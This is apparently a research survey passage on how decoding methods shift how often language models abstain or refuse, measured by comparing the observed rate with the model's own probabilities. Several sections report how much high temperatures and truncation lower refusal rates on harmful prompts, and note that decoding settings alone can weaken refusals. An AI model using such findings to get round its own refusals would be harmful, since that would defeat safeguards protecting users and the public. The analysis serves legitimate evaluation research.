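An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote Alpaca's training examples. It was instructed to put "noinput" in angle brackets wherever a task needed no input, and "nooutput" was probably its own variation. The *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, which documents a corrected version of the data, gives one example in which a nearly identical marker was a way of declining. The task was to create a logo representing the word "courage", which a text model can't do, and the response was "No Output" in angle brackets.

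The original data also had some completely empty responses, including one to a request for the area of a 4 cm by 5 cm rectangle. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), which experimented with both versions of the data, lists empty and "N/A" outputs among the faults that the cleaning fixed. So Yoshida and colleagues were not quite right that Alpaca's training data always contained full responses, and Alpaca may have learned some of its empty modes from the data.

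The marker was the mode for prompts including "What is C++?", an easy question that a model has no reason to decline. It was the most probable output because the marker has only one wording, while the probability of answering is divided among the many ways to describe C++.

### From empty outputs to "I don't know"

Stock phrases such as "I don't know" are also few and fixed, while long answers are numerous, so exact search should favour declining on open-ended prompts. This is inferred from the argument about distractors rather than measured. Yoshida makes the same inference about refusals, suggesting that a refusal might be the single most probable output even when the model puts the chance that it should refuse at only 1%.

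Declining can be a model's most probable output even if the model rarely declines. Suppose a model gives declining a total probability of 0.01, split equally among ten phrases, so that each phrase has a probability of 0.001. Each phrase is then more probable than any single answer if the other 0.99 is spread equally over more than 990 answers. Any request for a paragraph has far more than 990 possible answers.

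Yoshida extends the argument to models trained on human ratings. Ideally, such a model might spread its probability evenly over all responses that would get the top rating. For a request to write a sonnet, there could easily be 2^100 such responses, even with only two options for each word. If the model before this training sometimes writes "I can't." and a rater sometimes gives this the top rating by mistake, "I can't." will be the mode unless the product of those two probabilities is below 2^−100. At least one of them would then have to be below 2^−50, which is less than one in a quadrillion.

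But actual chat models are much less varied than this ideal. In July 2023, Yoshida asked GPT-4 20 times for a sonnet about language processing, and 18 of the poems began with "Upon". When a model concentrates its probability on fewer responses, its best answer becomes more probable, so a stock phrase is less likely to outrank it. Training on human ratings could therefore make it less common for the most probable response to be one that declines to answer, even if it also teaches the model to decline more often.

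Yoshida and colleagues printed 30 non-empty modes, ten chosen at random for each model, which allow a limited check. One was Alpaca's marker, and none was a worded abstention such as "I don't know". Several were wrong answers. For example, when the question was which British instrumental first topped the US charts, the modes of both Alpaca and Guanaco named "Apache" by The Shadows, but the reference answer is "Telstar" by The Tornados.

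These modes also limit how probable any particular phrase for declining can be. Guanaco's mode for "Is Daft Punk still together?" was "Yes, they are.", although the band broke up in 2021. That response had a log-probability of −8.81, or a probability of about 0.00015. Exact search guarantees that no other response was more probable, so "I don't know." had at most that probability, and even a hundred such phrases together had at most 1.5%. On this question, Guanaco's low probability for the stock phrases comes from its training, and no decoding rule is needed to explain it.

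Most of the prompts were ordinary answerable questions, so they are a poor test of when a model abstains. If a model has been trained to say "I don't know", that phrase might well be its most probable output on questions it can't answer. The experiments show that exact search favours whichever short, fixed output the model has learned to make probable enough, which in these models was usually an empty output or a marker.

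### Why a mode that declines is not calibrated abstention

The comparison between empty outputs and abstentions is limited because an empty output has nearly the same probability whatever the question is, while a useful abstention should become more probable when the model is less likely to know the answer.

Exact search abstains when the most probable abstaining phrase is more probable than the most probable single answer. The probability of the abstaining phrase may carry information about what the model knows, but the answer's probability also depends on how many ways there are to word a good answer, which has nothing to do with knowledge.

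Two invented cases show how exact search can go wrong. In the first, a user asks a model how to explain mathematics to children, which the model can do well. The model assigns "I don't know" a probability of 0.01 and its best complete answer a probability of 0.000000001, so exact search abstains. In the second, a user asks who wrote an obscure novel, which the model can't answer correctly. The model assigns "I don't know" a probability of 0.30 and a wrong name a probability of 0.35, so exact search returns the wrong name.

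Exact search makes more sense when every answer has the same short form, such as a single name. A model that hasn't learned who the author is will often spread its probability over many names, which makes it easier for "I don't know" to be the mode, as in the running example. Exact search doesn't help when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. Alpaca gave its incorrect sentence about "Apache" a probability of about 0.15, so an abstaining phrase would have needed a higher probability to be the mode.

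A high rate of declining under exact search is therefore no evidence that a model can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. To test that, researchers would need to compare answerable and unanswerable questions that allow similar numbers of responses.

### Attribute-conditional search

Yoshida and colleagues don't conclude that searching for the mode is hopeless. They propose attribute-conditional search, which looks for the most probable output among those with a chosen property:

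y* = the output y that maximizes P(y | x, A(y) = a)

Here A(y) is an attribute of the output, such as its length, and a is the required value. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output, or mode, of a Chinese–English translation model was empty. Among outputs of exactly 12 tokens, the most probable was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Nearly all the modes of a fixed length were fluent and relevant if the length was sufficient, so good outputs ranked just below the empty one. Exact search required too much computation beyond 12 tokens.

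For LLaMA, fixing the length would not have been enough. When Yoshida blocked empty responses, 17.2% of the modes were a fragment of LaTeX, a typesetting language. The researchers instead used an approximate method in which a classifier guides a beam search. At each step, they scored a partial response as

log P(partial response | x) + log P(A = a | x, partial response)

The classifier estimates the second term, the chance that the finished response will have the desired attribute. Here, the attribute was a high enough score from a separate model trained to rate responses. On 248 instructions, with a beam size of 5, human raters preferred the guided output 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam-search output 30.5% of the time, and the rest were ties.

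The choice of attribute can reverse the bias. Yoshida suggests that if a chatbot's mode is "I don't know", it would be more interesting to find the most probable response that attempts a reply. An exact search with that condition never returns a response that declines, so R is zero and the decoding bias is −D, or −0.40 on a question where the model gives declining a probability of 0.40. A condition that accepts justified abstentions as good responses would avoid this, but the classifier would then have to distinguish justified abstentions from unjustified ones.

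### Whether chat systems search for the mode

Chat systems don't normally search for the most probable response, either exactly or approximately. In 2023, Yoshida and colleagues described sampling as the dominant approach to text generation, and Aboulalaâ notes that even beam search is now rare in conversational systems. The computation that exact search requires is another obstacle, especially for long responses. So although exact search might favor declining, it is unlikely to make the chat models people use respond "I don't know" more often.

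## Length normalization and its effect on short answers

Translation systems that use beam search usually adjust scores to offset the advantage of short outputs. Since "I don't know" is short, the adjustment could also make a model abstain less often. The effect depends on the formula, and common formulas give different results even in a simple case.

### The formulas

Let s(y) be the log-probability of an output y, and |y| the number of tokens in it. The simplest correction divides one by the other:

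s(y) / |y|

Length normalization scores an output by its average log-probability per token. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, calls it a heuristic but notes that many systems use it. Yang and colleagues say it is popular because it has no setting to tune.

Google's translation system used a gentler version. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the engineers began with plain division, then divided by |y|^a instead and usually got the best results with a between 0.6 and 0.7. They finally settled on

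s(y) / lp(y), where lp(y) = (5 + |y|)^a / 6^a

Setting a to zero turns the correction off. The added 5 weakens it for short outputs. For example, increasing the output from 4 tokens to 30 multiplies the length by 7.5 but multiplies 5 + |y| by only 3.9.

A per-word reward adds a fixed bonus γ for each token:

s(y) + γ|y|

Yang and colleagues also describe a bounded reward, which stops increasing once the output reaches an expected length. In translation, that length is the length of the source sentence multiplied by a fixed ratio.

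None of these formulas changes the model's weights, so they count as part of the decoding rule under the fixed-weights test. Murray and Chiang prefer to treat them as changes to the model, because the adjusted scores no longer come from next-token probabilities that add up to one. R − D is the same under either label.

### What the corrections repaired in translation

Murray and Chiang compared a per-word reward with division by length on the Russian–English system whose wide beam had produced so many empty translations.

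| Score | BLEU, beam of 10 | BLEU, beam of 1,000 | Length relative to reference, beam of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 24.9 | 3.7 | 0.31 |
| Division by length | 26.2 | 25.3 | 1.02 |
| Per-word reward | 26.5 | 25.7 | 1.02 |

Both corrections recovered nearly all the lost quality. To set the reward, γ, they translated about 1,000 sentences, compared the output lengths with the human translations, and raised γ if the outputs were too short or lowered it if they were too long. The best value varied a lot, even between two systems with the same architecture and training data. With a beam of 10, it was 1.20 for French–English and 0.353 for English–French.

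Google's gains were smaller. On English–French, the length penalty alone raised BLEU from 30.3 to at most 31.2. A separate penalty for leaving parts of the source sentence untranslated raised it to 31.4 by itself, and adding the length penalty gave no improvement beyond that. Both penalties helped even less after reinforcement learning, which had already taught the model not to leave parts of the source out. Google used a = 0.2 by default.

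Stahlberg and Byrne tested dividing scores by output length using exact search, which makes no search errors. A normalized score can rise as an output grows, so their usual pruning rule fails, and they had to keep a separate threshold for each length. On the same subset of sentences as their fixed-length searches, normalization raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 and the relative length from 0.74 to 1.03. Plain beam search with a width of 10 still scored slightly higher, at 37.0. Normalization therefore corrected the output lengths but not all of the model's errors.

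In translation, the source sentence indicates roughly how long the output should be, so researchers can tell when a length correction is too strong. Questions give much less guidance about length. A good response to "Who wrote this novel?" could be a name, a paragraph or a statement that the model doesn't know.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a beam search has to choose between a 4-token response that declines to answer, with a log-probability of −3.0, and a 30-token answer with a log-probability of −12.0.

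| Score | Declining response | Answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −3.00 | −12.00 | Decline |
| Division by length | −0.75 | −0.40 | Answer |
| Google penalty, a = 0.2 | −2.77 | −8.43 | Decline |
| Google penalty, a = 0.6 | −2.35 | −4.17 | Decline |
| Google penalty, a = 1 | −2.00 | −2.06 | Decline |
| Reward of 0.2 per token | −2.20 | −6.00 | Decline |
| Reward of 0.5 per token | −1.00 | +3.00 | Answer |

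The declining response is about 8,100 (e⁹) times as probable as this particular answer, but dividing by length gives the answer the higher score. The Google penalty gives the declining response the higher score, even at a = 1, where the two scores are almost equal.

The answer has 26 more tokens than the declining response and starts 9 points behind, so it wins once 26γ exceeds 9, which happens at a γ of about 0.35. Every reward that Murray and Chiang tuned was above this value, though the lowest was only slightly above it. A bounded reward makes the switch less likely because it stops growing at the expected length. If that length is 20 tokens, a γ of 0.5 adds 2 points to the declining response and 10 to the answer, and the declining response still wins with a score of −1 against −2.

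If each answer's log-probability is divided by |y|^a, where |y| is the answer's length, the longer answer scores higher than the shorter one once a exceeds about 0.69. That value is within the range that Google's engineers found best for translation. A setting that makes little difference to translation quality could therefore determine whether a model declines to answer.

Length normalization can also favor declining. Suppose the competing answer is a two-token surname with a log-probability of −0.8, and "I don't know" has four tokens and a log-probability of −1.2. The surname has the higher uncorrected score. Dividing by length gives −0.40 for the surname and −0.30 for "I don't know", so the abstention then ranks higher.

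Length normalization also helps longer abstentions. The declining response in the table could continue for another 16 tokens, explaining that the model has no record of the book. If these tokens are easy to predict, at −0.05 each, the response's total falls to −3.8, but its average improves from −0.75 to −0.19, which beats the 30-token answer. Dividing by length is biased against short outputs with an improbable opening, which often describes a terse "I don't know" but not a fluent paragraph that declines to answer.

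### Where systems use these scores

Length normalization can affect the output only when a system compares several candidates. Ordinary sampling in a chat model generates and returns one response, so normalization has no effect there.

Software libraries let users adjust length normalization. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the text generation reference for its widely used Transformers library, describes a "length_penalty" setting that applies only to beam-based methods. The setting is the exponent a in |y|^a, the length term that divides an output's score. Despite the setting's name, a positive value favours longer outputs. An older version, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, gives a default of 1.0, which is plain division by length. For translation systems, OpenNMT's *Source code for onmt.translate.penalties* offers the Google penalty, averaging over length, or no correction.

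vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers, also uses a default exponent of 1.0 in its beam search. However, its code appears to count the tokens of the prompt as part of the length, which greatly weakens the correction. In the worked example, a prompt of only five tokens is enough to make the declining response win again (−3/9 = −0.33 against −12/35 = −0.34). Hugging Face's library once did the same, until a change recorded in GitLink's *Fix beam score calculation issue for decoder-only models* subtracted the prompt. Two programs with the same nominal setting could therefore differ in how often the same model declines.

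Researchers also use such scores to evaluate models on multiple-choice questions. They compute the probability of each option and choose the most probable one, instead of letting the model write a response. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a healthcare benchmark, uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks options exactly as dividing the log-probability by length does. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, also averages over tokens to reduce the advantage of short options. Where possible, it compares option letters instead of full answers, which removes most of that advantage.

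*JET* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities without any correction, and warns that wording and token length affect the result. It also doesn't add up the probabilities of different phrasings, so the score of a candidate such as "I don't know" understates D, and the score of a substantive answer with many possible phrasings is also too low. A rate of declining measured this way depends partly on the scoring formula and may not match how often the model declines when it writes freely.

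### Reranking samples

Some systems draw several samples and return the one with the highest average log-probability. OpenAI's older completions interface offers this through its "best_of" setting. The default is 1, which means no reranking, and the listed models are old ones such as davinci-002.

Length normalization could greatly raise or lower how often a system declines. Suppose a model declines with a total probability of 0.40, and the system draws five samples and returns the one with the highest average log-probability per token. If every declining response has a lower average than every answer, the system declines only when all five samples do, which happens 1% of the time (0.40⁵). If declining responses always have the higher average, the system declines whenever at least one sample does, which happens 92% of the time (1 − 0.60⁵). The decoding bias, measured as the difference from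 0.40, could thus be anywhere from −0.39 to +0.52.

The closest evidence comes from the selection of training data. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, took 20 responses to each of 800 mathematics problems and kept the five with the highest average log-probability according to a small model. This favoured responses with long individual reasoning steps. The first token of a step tends to be improbable because the reasoning could go in many directions there, and it lowers the average less when the step has more tokens.

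Two of their example steps begin with "But again". The short one has 8 tokens and an average of −2.15, and the long one has 67 tokens and an average of −0.41. The first token contributes −0.84 to the short step's average but only −0.08 to the long step's. The average for a brief "I don't know" would be lowered in the same way if its opening were improbable and the rest easy to predict.

The responses selected by averaging were shorter than the rest, at about 9,800 tokens on average compared with 15,400, even though average log-probability rose with total length among responses from the same model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger effect of step length, since responses from the model with the longest steps scored far above the others. They compared only attempts to solve mathematics problems, not answers with abstentions, so their results support the mechanism but provide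 little evidence of its size or direction when a model can decline to answer.

### Voting over samples

Self-consistency is a more common way to combine samples. The system generates several responses, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most frequent one. Response length doesn't directly affect which answer it returns, but how the system handles responses without an answer does.

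Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, studied how to calculate the accuracy of such votes from stored responses. They counted a response with a missing or out-of-range answer as a sample but not as a vote, so one correct answer wins against two such responses. "I don't know" to a multiple-choice question would normally fall into this group, so a single guess could outvote any number of abstentions.

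The alternative is to count all invalid outputs as one shared answer. This changed measured accuracy by at most 0.30 percentage points on questions where such outputs were rare, but by up to 49.11 points on another collection, where they made up 22.64% of the outputs. Many invalid outputs may be formatting failures rather than abstentions, so these figures show how much the counting rule matters, not how many abstentions voting discards.

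Gui and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to show the effect on declining. They consider a vote among 9 responses drawn at random from 20 stored ones, of which 8 give the same correct answer and 12 are wrong. If the 8 responses instead name the same author and the other 12 decline, D is 0.60.

| Treatment of declining responses | Rate of declining (R) | R − D |
|---|---|---|
| All count as one answer | 79.5% | +0.20 |
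| Each wording counts as a separate answer | 2.2% | −0.58 |
| They cast no vote | 0.1% | −0.60 |

The model and its samples are identical in all three rows. If the system discards responses that decline to answer, it almost always names an author, even though the model declined in most of its samples.

Counting declining responses together doesn't remove the bias either, because voting amplifies whichever option is most common. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) argues that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more certain to win. In the running example, where "I don't know" has a probability of 0.40 and three names have 0.20 each, a large enough vote would nearly always decline. If "I don't know" still had 0.40 but a single wrong name had 0.60, the vote would nearly always give the wrong name.

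A voting rule can also make a system decline more often. In one test, *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) generated seven candidate answers and returned one only if at least four agreed. Applied to seven pure samples in the running example, that rule would name an author only about 10% of the time, compared with 60% for a single sample. Otherwise the system would decline, usually because no answer had a majority.

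*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested a stricter rule on models that carry out tasks in several steps. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. A majority vote among the three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Agreement was useful for deciding when to answer, but it couldn't detect errors that the model repeated in every run.

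No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many worded abstentions are lost to voting or to reranking by average log-probability. The biases calculated here follow from the formulas and assumed probabilities, and their size in real systems is unknown. Measuring them would take fairly little work, because researchers could apply each rule to the same stored samples and compare R with D. They would need to keep the wording of responses that contain no valid answer, since abstentions and formatting errors look the same if both are logged only as "invalid".

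## Greedy decoding, temperature and truncation

A chat system usually generates one response and returns it, so length corrections, reranking and voting don't apply. The rule for picking each token can still change how often the system declines to answer.

Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation adds no bias because it draws each response with the probability the model assigns it. Greedy decoding, other temperatures and truncation change these probabilities, and can make the model decline more or less often.

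### How temperature changes the rate of declining

A temperature of T replaces the probability p of each token with

p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, before rescaling them to add up to one. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

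In the running example, "I don't know" has a probability of 0.40 and three names have 0.20 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the unnormalized weights are 0.16 for "I don't know" and 0.04 for each name, so the model declines 57% of the time (0.16/0.28). At a temperature of 2, the weights are 0.63 and 0.45, and it declines 32% of the time.

A second invented example reverses the pattern, with two ways to decline, "I don't know" at 0.30 and "I'm not sure" at 0.25, and only one name, at 0.45.

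| Openings | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Limit at very high T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One declines (0.40), three answer (0.20 each) | 100% | 57% | 40% | 32% | 25% |
| Two decline (0.30 and 0.25), one answers (0.45) | 0% | 43% | 55% | 61% | 67% |

In the second example, the model puts most of its probability on declining, but greedy decoding still answers every time. In both examples, whichever response (answering or declining) has its probability split among more openings is never chosen under greedy decoding and becomes more likely as the temperature rises. Squaring shrinks small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones, while taking the square root raises small probabilities by a larger factor. At very high temperatures, all the openings become equally likely, so the chance of declining depends only on how many openings each response has.

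The effect of temperature depends on how probable declining is, as well as on how divided the answers are. If a model has one way of declining, with probability 0.10, and one answer, with probability 0.90, it declines 1% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 25% of the time at a temperature of 2. Under greedy decoding, it never declines. Greedy decoding therefore tends to exaggerate whatever tendency training has produced. A model that gives declining a modest probability on most questions will decline even less often under greedy decoding or a low temperature, unless its answers are divided enough to offset this. A model that leans towards declining on most questions will usually decline even more often.

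These examples treat each opening as a single choice, but real systems apply the temperature at every token. Suppose the three names in the running example all follow the words "The novel was written by". The first token is then a choice between declining, with probability 0.40, and answering, with probability 0.60. Greedy decoding produces an answer, and the rate of declining is 31% at a temperature of 0.5 and 45% at a temperature of 2. D is still 0.40, but every effect has changed direction because the answers no longer compete with each other at the first token. The bias therefore depends on how the possible responses divide the probability at the token where declining and answering diverge, not just on how many responses there are.

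### Surface form competition

The division of probability among strings with the same meaning is called surface form competition. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Surface Form Competition*, using multiple-choice tests of the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The usual method in these tests was to pick the most probable option.

One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't among the options. A wrong option such as "Puddle" can then score higher than "Whirlpool bath". GPT-3 also correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A." Picking the most probable string favours meanings that can be worded in fewer ways.

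Holtzman and colleagues point out that this matters less for generated text, because a model that spreads its probability over many correct strings will still usually produce one of them. That holds for sampling, but greedy decoding has the same weakness as the multiple-choice method because it also compares individual candidates, not the total probability of each meaning. Aboulalaâ explains that choosing the most probable output is the best policy only if every output except one counts as equally wrong. Under that standard, "I'm not sure" is completely wrong when the target is "I don't know". If all ways of declining counted as the same, declining would be the best choice in the second example, with a probability of 0.55 against 0.45.

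The competition can hurt either declining or answering, depending on the question. Holtzman and colleagues remark that language models often give high probability to generic wrong answers such as "I don't know", which suggests that a stock phrase can gain from the competition. A guess at one famous name can also gain.

Their remedy could make models decline less often. It divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic string such as "the answer is:". For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one science test but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another. "I don't know" fits almost any question, so its probability after the generic string should be fairly high. If its probability is 0.10 after the question and 0.05 after the generic string, it scores 2. A name with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 scores 100 and wins, even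 though it was less likely after the question. The correction divides by the same number whether "I don't know" is a useful abstention or a bland reply, because the words are the same.

In a reply to this work, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed that the competition can change the outcome only if the probability left for all other strings exceeds the gap between the top two options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the gap is 0.20 and only 0.10 is left. Even if every remaining string meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still win. In the second example above, the gap is 0.15 and the remainder is 0.25, so regrouping can reverse the choice, as it does there.

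By the same reasoning, greedy decoding can pick the side with the smaller total probability only when no single opening has more than half the probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that models spread their probability less widely when the prompt lists the options. When the prompt also included two solved examples, surface form competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions. A free-text question lists no options, so their result doesn't rule out a larger effect there.

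### Truncation

Top-p truncation keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, deletes the rest and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. Suppose two names have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.42, and "I don't know" has 0.08. With top-p set to 0.9, the names together reach 0.92, so the decoder deletes "I don't know", and a model that would decline 8% of the time under pure sampling never declines.

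Truncation can also raise the rate of declining when the improbable openings are answers. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.50 and ten names have 0.05 each, the same setting keeps only eight of the names, and the rate of declining rises from 50% to 56%. The setting has no effect in the running example, because the three most probable openings total only 0.80, so the fourth is kept too.

A top-p of 0.9 never deletes more than 10% of the probability at a step, so at a temperature of 1 it can raise or lower the rate of declining at that step by at most ten percentage points. Greedy decoding can change the rate on a single question by much more. But if a model gives declining a probability of 0.05 on each of a thousand questions, top-p truncation could remove all of the roughly fifty abstentions that pure sampling would produce. Top-k truncation, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, has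 no ten-point limit because the tokens it deletes can have any total probability.

Many chat models are sampled with these settings. For the seven open models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, the developers' default or recommended top-p values range from 0.8 to 0.95. Six of the seven also use top-k, with k set to 20 or 64. A top-p of 0.8 can change a token's probability by at most 20 percentage points at one step.

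Temperature and truncation also interact. If the software applies the temperature first, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 to about 0.43, 0.40 and 0.17. The two names now total only 0.83, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps the declining response, and the model declines 17% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes truncation more likely to remove the declining response.

### Refusals at a temperature of 2

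Most of the direct measurements concern refusals, which have unusually uniform wording. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful prompts from one collection under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". In theory, this uniformity should make refusals more likely under greedy decoding and less likely as the temperature rises.

The researchers gave the seven models 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. Each model responded to every prompt once under greedy decoding and ten times each at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. A majority vote of three classifier models determined which responses were refusals. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the time on prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. The figure ranged from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and prompt collections. Earlier work had shown that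 decoding settings alone can weaken refusals in some open models.

The test included only prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding, so the refusal rate started at 100% and sampling could only lower it. The fall to 91.9% is therefore not clear evidence that a higher temperature makes the model less likely to refuse.

Suppose a model refuses each of 50 prompts with probability 0.9 and each of another 50 with probability 0.1. Greedy decoding refuses the first 50. Pure sampling refuses about 45 of those and about 5 of the others, so the overall refusal rate is still about 50%, even though sampling refuses only about 90% of the prompts that greedy decoding refuses.

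The paper doesn't report how often sampling refuses a prompt that greedy decoding did not. It reports only that sampling sometimes refuses harmless prompts that greedy decoding answers. However, an appendix table pools the paper's three prompt collections and gives refusal rates on all 1,300 harmful prompts, including those that greedy decoding failed to refuse.

| Model | Greedy refusals kept at T = 2 | Refusal rate on harmful prompts, greedy | Refusal rate on harmful prompts, T = 2 |
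|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9% | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.1% | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.0% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 93.7% | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87.0% | 86.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.5% | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 78.5% | 76.0% |

All seven models refused less often at the high temperature, but the average drop was about 3.5 percentage points, less than half the drop seen on the selected prompts. For Gemma-4-E2B, the refusal rate rose in one collection, from 83.5% to 85.1%.

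Some of the drop in refusals comes from incoherent text, which also counts as a failure to refuse. Qwen3.8-27B had the largest drop in refusals, but its rate of coherent answers to harmless prompts also fell, from 91.9% to 84.7% on the largest collection. In a pilot run at a temperature of 2, 99.97% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses were incoherent with its default truncation, so the researchers gave it a stricter truncation method.

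For Qwen2.5-7B, the published figures are enough to calculate how often sampling changed a refusal to a non-refusal, and the reverse. With greedy decoding, the model refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts. In an average round of sampling at a temperature of 2, it failed to refuse about 75 of those but refused about 40 of the other 281. Prompts it had not refused under greedy decoding were therefore about twice as likely to change as those it had (14% against 7%). Total refusals still fell because the model had refused far more prompts to begin with.

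Much of this model's loss of refusals also occurs at a temperature of 1. Among harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding, 4.3% of samples were coherent non-refusals at temperature 1, compared with 6.2% at temperature 2. Selecting prompts because the model refused them under greedy decoding would produce this kind of loss. Other models were more sensitive to temperature. On the largest collection, Qwen3.8-27B kept 94.5% of its greedy refusals at temperature 1, 92.8% at 1.5 and 84.0% at 2.

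Raising the temperature changed the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. On the same harmful prompts, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's samples that opened with a known refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at a temperature of 1 to 47.3% at a temperature of 2, while the share that refused in any wording fell only from about 96% to 93%. Counting refusals by matching stock phrases would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of temperature, and counting "I don't know" answers the same way carries the same risk.

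### Flips in both directions

Counting every change of decision, in either direction, avoids the selection problem. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every prompt five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Larsen turned truncation off, so the responses at temperature 1 are pure samples, the baseline for the fixed-weights test.

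Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses. When only responses at the same temperature were compared, the average share of such prompts rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

A model can flip even when it strongly favours one response, though. If it refuses a prompt 97% of the time, there is a 46% chance that at least one of 20 draws doesn't refuse. Flips show that the model's probability is divided between refusing and complying, so decoding can affect the outcome, but they don't show a bias towards either.

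Some flips don't reflect a real change of decision either. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Between 5% and 12% of prompts flipped even at a temperature of zero, where greedy decoding should always give the same response. Small rounding differences on the hardware can change which token is most probable. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text in all five greedy runs for only 154 prompts, and the judge still labelled 9 of those inconsistently.

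The compliance rate was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0%. This seems to mean that lower temperatures made these models comply more often than their own probabilities implied, a small bias against refusing. Larsen suggests instead that sampling at 1.0 produced less coherent responses, which failed to engage with the request. Fewer full compliances could also mean more partial ones rather than more refusals. The result is therefore weak evidence of a bias, but it does count against the idea that ordinary sampling steadily reduces refusals. It doesn't contradict the drop in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, which compared greedy decoding with a temperature twice the highest that Larsen tried.

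Most of the unstable prompts were borderline. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material had fewer than 16 of their 20 labels in agreement, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did.

### Temperature and abstention

Refusals may be a poor guide to abstention, and there is much less evidence about abstention itself. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. Their main experiment added an "Unknown" option to questions that models could otherwise answer. They also varied the temperature from 0 to 2.0 in six steps for two models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on two sets of 500 true-or-false logic questions. Every question had a definite answer, so every abstention was a mistake.

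Models abstained slightly more often at higher temperatures. Between temperatures of 0 and 2.0, Olmo's abstention rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on one set of questions, the largest increase, and Gemini's rose by 5.2 points on the other set. In the remaining two combinations of model and question set, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. These rates cover all the questions, whatever the model did at temperature 0, so the selection objection doesn't apply.

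This result is in the opposite direction to the drop in refusals at a temperature of 2, but the arithmetic allows either. It isn't a clean test of the arithmetic, because the models reasoned step by step before choosing an option. The temperature affected every token of that reasoning, and a mistake there could have led a model to "Unknown" for reasons unrelated to how the probability was divided between "Unknown" and the other options. Olmo also needed truncation to the top 20 tokens, because without it none of its responses at a temperature of 2.0 reached a final answer.

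A free-text "I don't know" can take many forms, unlike the single word "Unknown", so temperature might affect it quite differently. Measuring that would require comparing greedy decoding with pure sampling on the same open-ended questions and counting changes in both directions, which none of these studies did.

In some deployments, users can't change the temperature. Ling and colleagues left DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano out of this test because the spread of their answers was the same at temperatures of 0 and 2, which suggests that the service ignored the setting. A partner company ran the models on its own hardware, where they performed very differently from the public versions, so the public services may handle temperature differently.

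## Left-to-right generation and early commitment

Greedy decoding and sampling both generate text from left to right and never delete a token. Some critics argue that this design gives a language model no real way to decline to answer, whatever the temperature or truncation setting. They sometimes blame the softmax function and sometimes the model's inability to revise earlier tokens.

### Softmax and the chain rule

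Because softmax probabilities add up to one, the model has to put all its probability on tokens at every step, and it has no separate output for "no basis for an answer". Critics also point out that a spread-out distribution is ambiguous. A model asked when *Casino Royale* came out may divide its probability among several years because more than one film has that title, but it may do the same for a film missing from its training data because it is guessing. The probabilities can look alike, although the first question calls for a clarification and the second for an admission of ignorance.

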